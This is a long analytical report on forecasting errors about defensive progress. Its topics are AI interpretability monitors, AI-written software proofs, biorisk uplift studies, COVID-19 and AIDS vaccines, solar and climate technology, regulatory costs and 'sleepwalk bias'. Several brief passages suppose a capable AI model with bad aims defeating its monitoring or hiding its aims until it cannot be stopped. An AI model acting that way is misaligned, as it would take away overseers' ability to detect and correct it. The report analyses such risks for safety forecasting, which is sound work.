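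On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its priorities from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months, as Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team was having more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and tools that do this were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. The team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

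If "by 2027" meant before the year begins, Anthropic has almost certainly missed the target. If it meant by the end of the year, about 13 months remain, but the tools would have to improve a great deal. The best guess in both cases is a negative signed error. A target for practical use, rather than for the reliability Amodei wanted, would have done better. If someone had asked in 2025 whether an AI company would be using interpretability tools to monitor its working models by the end of 2026, the answer would now be yes.

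### AI-written proofs about software

Formal verification is the strongest candidate for an advance that forecasters under-predicted. It uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what the program should do. A small, trusted program checks every step of the proof. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input within its scope, including those an attacker would choose. Even with better tools, attackers cannot break what the proof guarantees and have to find a weakness outside it.

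Formal verification was rare for decades because it took so much work. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware) with about 8,700 lines of code. Verifying it took 20 person-years and about 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof and half a working day per line of code.

Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, used these figures in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (December 2025). He argued that most developers skipped verification because the proofs cost more than the bugs they would prevent, and that AI would lower that cost. AI fabrications would do little damage because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. AI would also increase demand for verification, since people cannot carefully review all the code that AI systems write. The hard part would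 become writing a specification that accurately describes what the developer wants. Kleppmann gave no probability or deadline.

Language models were already getting better at verifying programs by then. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reported that models' success rate on verification problems in Dafny, a programming language designed for such problems, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. On the paper's own, harder task of writing a verified program from a specification, models succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny but only 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians use.

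Sceptics of formal verification mostly doubted that it could prove an AI system would not cause harm in the physical world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson responded to researchers who hoped for such proofs. He argued that the proofs would need models of people, bodies and machines that nobody knows how to build, and that AI was unlikely to overcome this in time. His argument doesn't rule out AI verifying a great deal of ordinary software.

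In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) also describes cases in which Claude found and patched bugs before proving the properties. This is a very large advance in cyber defence by the standards of seL4, an earlier formally verified operating-system kernel.

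However, the proofs are much narrower than the one for seL4, which showed that the kernel did everything its specification required. One of the new proofs, for a library used with RISC-V chips, shows that certain test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error. It applies only to programs that do one thing at a time and to inputs up to a set size, and it does not show that the library gives the right answer. When developers change the code, somebody has to prove the new version safe.

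The result supports Kleppmann's argument about cost, but an AI company and its partner verifying 123 libraries does not yet make verification mainstream. His prediction has no deadline, so the proofs cannot be called early or late. The result does not affect Dickson's argument about the physical world. A forecaster who had projected the cost of seL4 forward would have been badly wrong, with a strongly positive signed error. But that forecast is imagined, so it is weak evidence about what forecasters believed.

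Formal verification is also a selected example, since it stands out because it went well. Anyone who looks back over dozens of lines of defensive research will find one that went better than expected. Suppose that in 2024 forecasters had given each of 20 defensive advances a 10% chance of success by the end of 2026. If those probabilities were right and the outcomes were independent, two would succeed on average, and the chance of at least one success would be 88%. To show under-prediction, a researcher would need the whole list of 20, written down before the outcomes were known.

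Even a confirmed surprise would be only weak evidence for the relative claim. An AI uses mathematics and programming to prove a program safe, and AI capability in mathematics had already exceeded forecasts, so treating the surprise about defence as separate evidence would partly count the same surprise twice.

### Two studies of biological risk

Experts have also forecast how much safeguards would reduce the risk of a human-caused epidemic. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised the estimate under various assumptions about AI and about protective measures. These were the median expert's answers:

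| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of genetic orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards on models included keeping the weights of the most advanced ones private and protecting them against jailbreaks. Screening meant that major economies would legally require companies that make synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk from AI (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). Experts who answer like this are taking defence into account. If their forecasts of overall risk still give it too little weight, the more likely reason is that they doubt governments and companies will adopt the measures. The 0.4% figure doesn't reflect that doubt because it assumes adoption.

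Nobody has tested this forecast, and testing it by waiting would be very slow. Even if all the assumptions came true, the chance of a decade with no such epidemic would be about 96% at an annual risk of 0.4% and about 88% at 1.25%, so a decade without one would hardly help anyone decide which figure was right. Researchers could learn more from separate questions that can be answered sooner, such as how often screening companies catch disguised test orders.

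The study's one clear forecasting error was about the threat. The experts put the annual risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in laboratory experiments. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full paper, reports that the median respondent expected AI to match such a team only after 2030. When the researchers had human experts take the test for comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already passed that level by April 2025.

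A later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found the opposite error. It compared forecasts with the results of a laboratory trial by Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories often use to carry genes. One randomly chosen group could use only the internet. The other could also use several language models from summer 2025, some of which the researchers had arranged to use without biological safeguards.

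Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

| Group of novices | Median forecast | Superforecasters | Virologists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 8% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 16% | 40% | 5.2% |

The signed error was −5.4 points for the internet group and −21.8 points for the group with AI. The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, although the forecaster groups were small and the differences between them are uncertain. The virologists may have forgotten how hard their routine work is for a beginner.

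The percentages correspond to about five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it. With so few successes, the true rate for the AI group could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. The trial therefore rules out a success rate of 27%, but it does not show that AI was useless, because the data would also fit a gain of up to six percentage points over the internet alone.

After Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results, 65 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The outbreak question also counted accidents and required either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters still expected AI to become more helpful. Their median forecast for the success rate in a repeat of the trial was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

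The figure fell from 0.3% to 0.2% because forecasters had overestimated how much the models could help a novice, which is an error about the threat. The lower figure would therefore hold only until models could give novices real help. A forecaster who sees only the fall might conclude that defences had turned out better than expected, but nothing about the defences had changed, and the researchers had deliberately removed some of them.

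The trial also does not show whether forecasters overestimated or underestimated the biological threat. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did. Epoch AI concluded that respondents had underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But OpenAI first applied the "high" level as a precaution, saying that it lacked definitive evidence of such help. Models may have had the necessary knowledge before novices could use it successfully in a laboratory.

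### Direction and weight of each case

The errors below concern defence, except those in the last two rows. Weight is how much each case should count in judging whether forecasters under-predict defensive progress.

| Case | Forecast or target | Outcome by December 2026 | Signed error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points | Modest: a scored forecast, but only one test and a result within the expected range |
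| Unrestricted attacks on image recognition | Even chance by September 2026 | Still open in November 2025 | None shown | Very low |
| OpenAI's superalignment goal | Core problems solved by July 2027 | Team disbanded in 2024 | Probably negative | Low: a target without a probability |
| Anthropic's interpretability goal | Most model problems reliably detected by 2027 | In use for monitoring, but not reliable enough to be a primary defence | Probably negative | Low: a target, and perhaps a year left |
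| AI-written software proofs | Mainstream use, with no date | Security proofs for 123 libraries | Probably positive, but impossible to calculate | Low: no numerical forecast, and chosen because it succeeded |
| Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics | Annual risk cut from 1.25% to 0.4% | Untested | Unknown | None yet |
| AI matching top virologists on a test | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Positive, for the threat | None for defence |
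| Novices with AI in a laboratory | 27% succeed | 5.2% succeeded | −21.8 points, for the threat | None for defence |

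## Forecasts of protective technology in other fields

AI safety has only one scored forecast of defensive progress, so forecasters have to look for evidence in other fields. Vaccines, clean energy and pollution controls all have longer records, and forecasters have made large errors there, predicting far too much progress in some cases and far too little in others.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Vaccines traditionally take five to ten years to develop. The first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days from the sequencing of the virus's genome (Pencelli, Clemens and colleagues, *Pandemic preparedness and response*, 2025). Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine at the start of December 2020. The United States authorised it for emergency use the following week, and the European Union approved it conditionally on 21 December. In the main trial, which had two groups of about the same size, 162 people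 fell ill after a placebo and eight after the vaccine, so the vaccine cut the rate of illness by 95%.

Bloomberg Businessweek's *Covid-19 Vaccine Is a Long Way Off, Forecasters Say* (2020) reported that in May 2020, superforecasters working for the company Good Judgment gave a 9% chance that the United States would distribute enough approved vaccine for 25 million people by the end of March 2021, and a 34% chance by the end of September. The country reached that level around the beginning of February. The 9% forecast therefore scores 0.83 on the Brier scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). This is far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

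Cabral, Braga and Mota (2021), in *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*, asked over 1,200 virus researchers whether a vaccine was likely to be available within 18 months. About 63% thought so, 24% thought it would take longer, and the rest did not know. The majority was right, and a vaccine arrived almost a year before the 18 months were up. But a researcher who answered "likely" might have expected a vaccine in eight months or in 17, so the survey does not show whether respondents expected it later than it came.

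In late June 2020, Kane, Moyer and colleagues asked 28 vaccine specialists, with a median of 25 years' experience, for the soonest, latest and most likely dates of three milestones in the United States or Canada (*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, 2020). The specialists' average soonest date for a vaccine available to the general public was June 2021, and their average best guess was September or October, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *McGill-CMU Study* (2020). Every American adult was eligible for one by 19 April 2021, before even the average soonest date. The specialists also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show that a vaccine worked.

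McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu (2022) ran four monthly surveys from June to September 2020 for *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*. Ten specialists and 11 forecasters from the top 1% of the Metaculus site took part, and the researchers averaged their probability distributions with equal weights.

The last of these forecasts, in October, came from a model in *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, a paper for the Center for Global development, a think tank. McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020) showed 16 experts how often past vaccines had passed each stage of testing and asked them to adjust those rates for COVID-19. They then simulated the progress of all the candidates thousands of times. They estimated a 50% chance of an approved vaccine by the end of April 2021 and an 85% chance by the end of that year. Conditional approvals counted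 but emergency authorisations did not, so the European decision in December 2020 counted.

| Forecast | Made in | Median or best guess | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and colleagues: results from a trial with at least 5,000 people | June 2020 | March 2021 | By December 2020 |
| Kane and colleagues: available to those at highest risk | June 2020 | March or April 2021 | December 2020 |
| Kane and colleagues: available to the general public | June 2020 | September or October 2021 | April 2021 |
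| McAndrew and colleagues: a vaccine shows at least 70% efficacy | June 2020 | August 2021 | By December 2020 |
| McAndrew and colleagues: approval in the US or EU | June 2020 | May 2021 | December 2020 |
| McAndrew and colleagues: US emergency authorisation | September 2020 | January 2021 | December 2020 |
| McDonnell and colleagues: full or conditional approval | October 2020 | April 2021 | December 2020 |

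Every forecast in the table put approval too late. McAndrew and colleagues describe their forecast of the approval date as accurate, which fits the September survey but not the earlier ones. The September forecast looks good partly because so little time was left. If "January" means the middle of the month, the median forecast wait was 107 days and the actual wait was 71, about two-thirds as long. In June, the actual wait was a little over half the median forecast. The proportional error shrank between the two surveys, but by much less than the error in days.

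The error on efficacy was larger. In August 2020, the pooled median for a vaccine with emergency authorisation was 50%, so the signed error was +45 points. McAndrew and colleagues found that participants collectively gave a 51% chance that efficacy would be 50% or less, although the US regulator had set 50% as its minimum for approval. The participants underestimated the Oxford and AstraZeneca vaccine by less, with a median of 55% against a reported result of 61%. The big surprise was mRNA technology, which nobody had yet used in an approved vaccine. In July, participants had expected DNA and RNA vaccines to work less well than those made from proteins or inactivated virus.

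Forecasters most likely predicted dates that were too late because they started from the wrong reference class. McAndrew and colleagues suggest that their participants relied on the history of vaccines developed through the standard process. Saloni Dattani, who had forecast in August 2020 that the 25 million threshold would be reached around February, argued similarly in UnHerd (2020) that other forecasters had used "peacetime" timelines and had listened too closely to experts who were trying to manage expectations. Developers normally run one phase of testing at a time, with limited money, but in 2020 they had record funding and overlapped the phases. The virus also mutated slowly, and most patients cleared it on their own, which suggested that a vaccine could prompt the same immune response.

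Officials and companies had given earlier dates. Kane and colleagues note that US officials were talking about early 2021, and McDonnell and colleagues warned that most forecasts came from governments or companies with strong incentives to show progress. In this case those sources were closer to the truth than the independent experts, although it is usually sensible to discount them.

The forecasts of production were also too low. McDonnell and colleagues expected manufacturers to take more than a year to make enough vaccine for the world's 50 million medical staff. By early February 2021, health services worldwide had given about 100 million doses, enough for two doses each for 50 million people, although many went to people who were not medical staff. Most of the experts in that study correctly predicted that the first vaccines would not end the pandemic on their own, and new variants later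 infected many vaccinated people.

These studies are strong evidence about COVID-19 vaccines, but they all forecast the same event, so their errors are not independent. If the leading trials had failed, nearly every forecast in the table would have been too early. An estimate of how often forecasters under-predict protective technology should therefore count COVID-19 vaccines as roughly one case.

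### The AIDS vaccine

In April 1984, Margaret Heckler, the US secretary of health and human services, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. She said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Taken literally, her forecast was off by only about a year, since the first American trial began in 1987, but many people took it as a promise of a working vaccine. More than 40 years later, no HIV vaccine has been licensed. The best result from a large trial, in Thailand in 2009, was about 31% efficacy.

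HIV's biology made a vaccine much harder to develop than one for COVID-19. The virus mutates quickly and inserts its genes into immune cells. Almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so researchers had no successful immune response to copy. Scientists knew little of this when Heckler made her forecast in 1984, because they had only just identified the virus.

Other defences against HIV did arrive. From 1996, drug combinations kept infected people alive, and American deaths from HIV fell by more than half between 1995 and 1997. In 2012 the US regulator approved a daily pill that prevents infection. Someone who wrongly forecast an AIDS vaccine by 2000 would still have been right to forecast a steep fall in American deaths by then. A forecast about one method can therefore have a negative signed error even if the forecaster was right to expect progress against the threat.

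### Climate technology in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The two cases so far are single technologies that people remember because one succeeded and the other failed. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is less prone to this selection bias because its organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, and 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

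Two of the climate questions were about protective technologies. One was about green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity and could replace fossil fuels in industries such as steelmaking. The other was about direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the results with the median forecasts. For the AI questions, it also calculated the probability that participants had given to the results that occurred.

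| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen in 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured from the air in 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | Occurred |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% | Occurred |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Occurred |
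| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Occurred |

Superforecasters expected 32 times as much direct air capture as the industry achieved, and experts expected 60 times as much, so the signed errors are −5 and −5.9 doublings. But a single plant can change the total by a large amount. One under construction in Texas had a planned capacity of 0.5 million tonnes a year. If it had run at full capacity throughout 2024, the total would have been above the superforecasters' forecast and close to the experts'.

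The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on all six questions. As a result, their errors were smaller on AI but larger on hydrogen and air capture, so the AI results alone would have been a poor guide to which group to trust on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate when the experts were forecasting in their own fields.

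The tournament is weak evidence against the relative claim, that defence exceeds its forecasts by more than capability does. The same people underestimated an AI capability and overestimated two protective climate technologies. But the difference may be explained just as well by the fact that the AI questions were about software and the climate questions were about factories and machinery. Carbon capture also does not defend against AI, so the two errors do not measure the margin between a threat and its own defences.

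The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. On average, individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute thinks the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

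Such questions can make the no-change rule look more accurate than it is over short periods. Suppose there are 30 independent events, each with a true chance of 5%. There is a 21% chance that none of them happens. In that case, someone who answered 0% every time gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while someone who correctly answered 5% gets 0.0025. Over many such sets of questions, the 5% forecast scores better, with an average of 0.0475 against 0.05. A forecaster of defensive progress should still start from the trend, since skilled people did not improve on it in the tournament. But the tournament's results do not show that sudden advances are rarer than forecasters think.

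The institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose views on long-run risks to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who were right about hydrogen or mathematics benchmarks were not consistently more or less worried about catastrophe. The participants' scores were close together and rested on only 38 questions, so the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. For now, correctly predicting slow progress on a defence is little reason to trust someone more about the risk of extinction. More of the questions resolve in 2030.

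### Solar power

Forecasts of solar power, by contrast, underestimated progress. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The actual rate was 15%. Over ten years, the cost falls by 23% at 2.6% a year, 46% at 6%, and 80% at 15%.

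The projections came from nine teams whose models help guide climate policy. Projections show what would follow from certain assumptions, and some of the scenarios assumed weak climate policies. But Way and colleagues found that projected costs were consistently too high even in the scenarios with the strongest policies and fastest innovation.

The design of the models was part of the cause. They calculate the cheapest way to supply energy, often assuming perfect knowledge of future prices, so without restrictions they would project solar farms being built implausibly fast. To prevent this, the modellers limited how fast solar could grow and set a minimum cost, but real costs repeatedly fell below that minimum. Every such restriction makes a technology look slower or more expensive, so the errors did not cancel out.

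Wright's law, a simpler method, holds that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, ten doublings reduce the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its starting value. A forecast for 2020 based on this law, published in 2010, was far more accurate than any of the projections. A newer version, which also estimates the uncertainty of its forecasts, performed as intended in about 6,000 tests on historical data from 50 technologies.

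Even methods of this kind can underestimate progress. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared them with experts' forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. The models did better, and their ranges contained the true cost much more often. But the median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which would make the six errors related. Beiter, Wiser and colleagues report in *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs* that wind power costs also fell far more in five years than experts had predicted in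 2015. When surveyed again in 2020, experts halved their forecast of costs in 2050.

Solar and wind are unusual, however. Way and colleagues point out that the costs of most technologies stay roughly constant after adjusting for inflation. Capturing carbon dioxide at industrial sites has not become cheaper in 50 years of use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Using solar power as the reference class for protective technology would mean choosing one of its greatest successes.

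Green hydrogen shows how easily this can go wrong. A hydrogen plant needs supporting equipment, engineering and construction as well as electrolysers, the devices that make hydrogen by splitting water. The comparison with solar looked reasonable because electrolyser costs had been falling, but *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that projections of the other costs can differ greatly even if analysts agree on how fast costs fall with experience. Analysts also have to decide whether experience with one design or in one country lowers costs for others, and they have little early data to guide them.

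### The cost of environmental rules

Before a government agency limits pollution, it usually estimates what companies will pay to comply. If complying costs less than estimated, the signed error is positive. In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared such estimates with the costs researchers later found. In a 1999 working version covering 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, Harrington and colleagues reported that the estimated total cost was too high for 12 and too low for six.

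A rule can cost less than expected because it achieves less, so an overestimated cost doesn't always mean that forecasters underestimated progress in protection. Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 1,000 tonnes of pollution at $1,000 a tonne, for a total of $1 million. If some companies ignore the rule and the rest remove 700 tonnes at the predicted price, the total is $700,000. The agency has overestimated the cost by $300,000, although nobody has found a cheaper way to remove pollution.

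Harrington and colleagues found that much of the difference came from errors of this kind, in which agencies misjudged how much pollution there would have been without the rule or companies did not fully comply. Estimates of cost per unit were too low about as often as too high for ordinary rules from the two main US agencies, but they were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. These rules let companies look for the cheapest way to cut pollution, and unexpected innovation seems to have been an important reason they cost less than estimated.

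Most studies have found that regulators overestimate costs, but the way researchers summarise the errors can also mislead. Simpson (2014), in *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?*, notes that one common measure is the average ratio of predicted to actual cost. If an agency predicts twice the true cost of one rule and half the true cost of another, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25. The agency appears to overestimate costs by 25% although its two errors are equal and opposite. Measuring the errors in doublings avoids this, because they are then +1 and −1, which average to zero.

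Later research found a weaker pattern. *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation* reports 34 comparisons from nine case studies, which suggest a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, regulators overestimated benefits by at least 25% in ten of the 22 benefit comparisons, underestimated them in six, and were fairly accurate in the other six. Regulators seem to have expected slightly more protection than they got, at a slightly higher cost, so the cost record alone would overstate how well protection did against its forecasts.

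### What the early arrivals had in common

The five technologies differ in several ways that could explain why some beat their forecasts and others fell short.

| Technology | Working version at the time of the forecast | Buyers | Mass production | Threat that adapts | Compared with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | In human trials by mid-2020 | Governments, in advance | Yes | Slowly at first | Earlier and more effective |
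| Solar power | On sale for decades | A large market with government support | Yes | No | Much cheaper |
| Green hydrogen | Yes | Few at current prices | Partly | No | More expensive |
| Direct air capture | A few small plants | Few | No | No | Far less |
| AIDS vaccine | None | None yet | None yet | Yes, quickly | No licensed vaccine |

Having a working prototype and no adversary was not enough for hydrogen or air capture, which both lacked a large number of customers and a product that factories could make in identical copies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) gives some support for the importance of identical copies. It describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each project needs its own design. Researchers then use these ratings, instead of direct cost forecasts from the experts, to estimate how fast costs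 will fall. When tested on solar, wind and concentrated solar power, the method gave ranges that largely overlapped with actual costs.

Five cases can fit many explanations, and these conditions explain the speed of progress better than they explain forecasting errors. If everyone knows that solar panels are easy to mass-produce, their forecasts should already allow for it. A favourable condition leads to under-prediction only if forecasters give it too little weight. In 2020, forecasters gave too little weight to the money and the overlapping trials. The energy modellers built in limits that solar power exceeded. For AI safety, a forecaster therefore has to check both whether a condition holds and whether existing forecasts already include it.

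Some AI defences already have working versions, such as the misuse filters and monitoring tools that companies use and the proofs Claude has written about the security of ordinary software. But nobody has demonstrated a method for aligning systems much more capable than people. Anyone forecasting a date for such a method is closer to Heckler's position in 1984 than to that of vaccine forecasters in mid-2020, who by August could see 26 candidates in human trials.

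AI companies have plenty of money, but safety research has to compete for it, as OpenAI's superalignment team did for computing power. Governments bought COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, which removed much of the risk for manufacturers. No comparable buyer has promised to pay for an alignment method. A binding safety standard could create some of the same demand, especially if it let developers find the cheapest way to meet it, as the incentive-based pollution rules did.

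Software is even easier to copy than a vaccine, so a company can add a new filter to every running copy of a model at little cost. This is AI safety's main advantage over direct air capture. But a safeguard may need new training and testing for each new model, and to that extent AI defences resemble air capture plants that engineers must design one at a time.

Unlike solar panels, AI defences also face adversaries. People who want to misuse a model study its safeguards and change their methods. A sufficiently capable model with bad aims could try to defeat its monitoring. Some defences, such as a correct proof about a program, leave an adversary fewer ways to attack.

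The vaccine developers also had the advantage of a quick and decisive test. COVID-19 was so common that a trial could count 170 cases within months and show that the vaccine worked. AI developers can test a misuse filter in a similar way, by having skilled attackers try to break it, but they cannot test in advance whether an alignment method would prevent a catastrophe caused by a system that does not exist yet. The vaccine record is therefore a more reasonable guide to forecasts about filters than to forecasts about alignment methods, although attackers adapt to filters much faster than the virus adapted in 2020.

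## Why forecasts of defence go wrong, in both directions

COVID-19 vaccines came earlier than most forecasters expected, and an AIDS vaccine has never come, so a forecaster can't correct for past errors by always expecting more progress or always expecting less. Knowing why each kind of error happens and how to spot it in one's own reasoning helps more. Researchers have measured some causes of over-prediction, but the case for under-prediction rests mostly on argument and historical examples.

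### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for the habit of predicting that people will let a disaster happen when they will in fact act to avert it. His examples include Karl Marx's belief that the ruling classes would do nothing to prevent a bloody revolution, predictions that the world would run short of resources, and the Y2K fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. He argues that most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

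Schubert suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend, such as a rise in cyberattacks, is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Predicting the response means guessing which companies will repair their software, what insurers will demand and how well any of it will work. A forecaster who skips that part has in effect assumed no response. The other is that people mistake warnings for predictions.

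*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) found the same assumption in many stories about AI. In one of them, by Marius Hobbhahn, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert replied that people would react much more strongly, because the harm would come from a new and poorly understood technology that was growing more powerful every year. Barnett thought events in 2023 supported Schubert. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety and Britain had held a summit, although AI had done little harm so far. Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that by 2035 the United States would adopt sensible rules for uncovering deception in the most powerful models.

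That forecast is still open, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Forecasters therefore have to ask whether a response will last, as well as whether it will begin. The response may also be a bad one. Barnett worried more about clumsy laws than about inaction, and cited a 1998 US copyright law that banned people from bypassing digital locks even when they were not infringing copyright. Some critics say the law discouraged research on cryptography.

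Readers of Schubert's essay objected that he had cherry-picked his examples, and replied with disasters that people failed to prevent. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, and the crew still did not fill the lifeboats. Major fisheries collapsed even though people had foreseen it. One reader pointed out that a fair test would need a representative sample of predictions and warnings, which would be hard to collect.

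Schubert answered that his claim was about forecasts, so a disaster alone doesn't refute it. Suppose forecasters expect people to fail to avert 60 out of 100 threats, but people fail to avert only 40. The forecasters have shown sleepwalk bias, even though a critic could cite 40 disasters. A collapsed fishery counts against Schubert only if forecasters had wrongly expected someone to save it. This is a good defence of the idea, but it doesn't show that the bias exists, and Schubert's own list can't show how common it is.

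He also claimed less than some of his critics supposed. He called the bias one consideration among several, which stronger ones could outweigh, and he allowed that people who study existential risk might have overcome it or even overcorrected. He later added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- People cannot easily tell whether it is coming. Schubert's examples are the 2008 financial crisis and possibly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities.
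- People can see the danger, but other concerns feel more urgent.
- Conflict gets in the way, or everyone hopes that someone else will pay.
- The problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

He guesses that people distinguish too little between threats that meet these conditions and threats that do not. If so, a forecaster who expects the same weak response to everything will be too pessimistic about AI-written scam emails, which do visible harm, and perhaps too optimistic about a system that hides its aims until nobody can stop it. The sign of this mistake is a scenario that lists what AI will do each year but includes no dated action by anyone else.

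### Warnings read as predictions

Schubert thinks people switch between warning of what will happen if nobody acts and predicting what will actually happen, partly because "disaster will follow if no action is taken" alarms few people when everyone knows that somebody will do something. An unconditional prediction of disaster is more alarming, and may prompt work that prevents the disaster and so makes the prediction wrong.

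This confusion can also distort the record researchers use to look for bias. One of Schubert's readers listed Thomas Malthus's claim that the world would run out of food as a failed prediction. Another replied that Malthus had said this would happen only if population grew without limit, which it did not. If that is right, Malthus gave a warning, and counting it as a failed prediction makes past forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. Some of the apparent evidence for sleepwalk bias may come from scoring errors of this kind. Schubert concedes that several of his examples could be read as warnings.

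An exchange in 2023 shows why the distinction matters for AI. Rob Bensinger had published ten reasons to expect "AGI ruin", and Schubert noted that nine were about AI systems and only one was about how society would respond. Schubert wrote that such a list makes a good warning, but that a prediction has to take the response into account "in a big way". Bensinger (2023), in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, replied that he did mean it as a prediction, and that it did not depend on knowing how society would behave. He argued that governments might panic and delay AI by five years, or even 20, but the alignment problem would remain, so he would still expect catastrophe if superintelligence came in 2055 instead of 2035.

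Schubert saw a tension between being unsure about the response and being fairly sure of doom. Bensinger agreed, and said this uncertainty was one of his main reasons for hope. How much hope it justifies depends on how much a strong response would reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is 80% with a weak response, and weak and strong responses are equally likely. If a strong response would cut the risk to 20%, the overall risk is 50%. If it would cut the risk only to 70%, the overall risk is 75%, which is worrying even to someone who can't predict the political response. So Bensinger can avoid sleepwalk bias and still be very pessimistic, provided he is right about how hard alignment is.

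One way to tell whether a forecast is a prediction or a warning is to add "if nobody does anything more about it" to the end. If the probability still looks right, the forecast is probably a warning. Schubert's own test for a prediction is whether the forecaster would bet on it.

### Solutions and routes that nobody has listed

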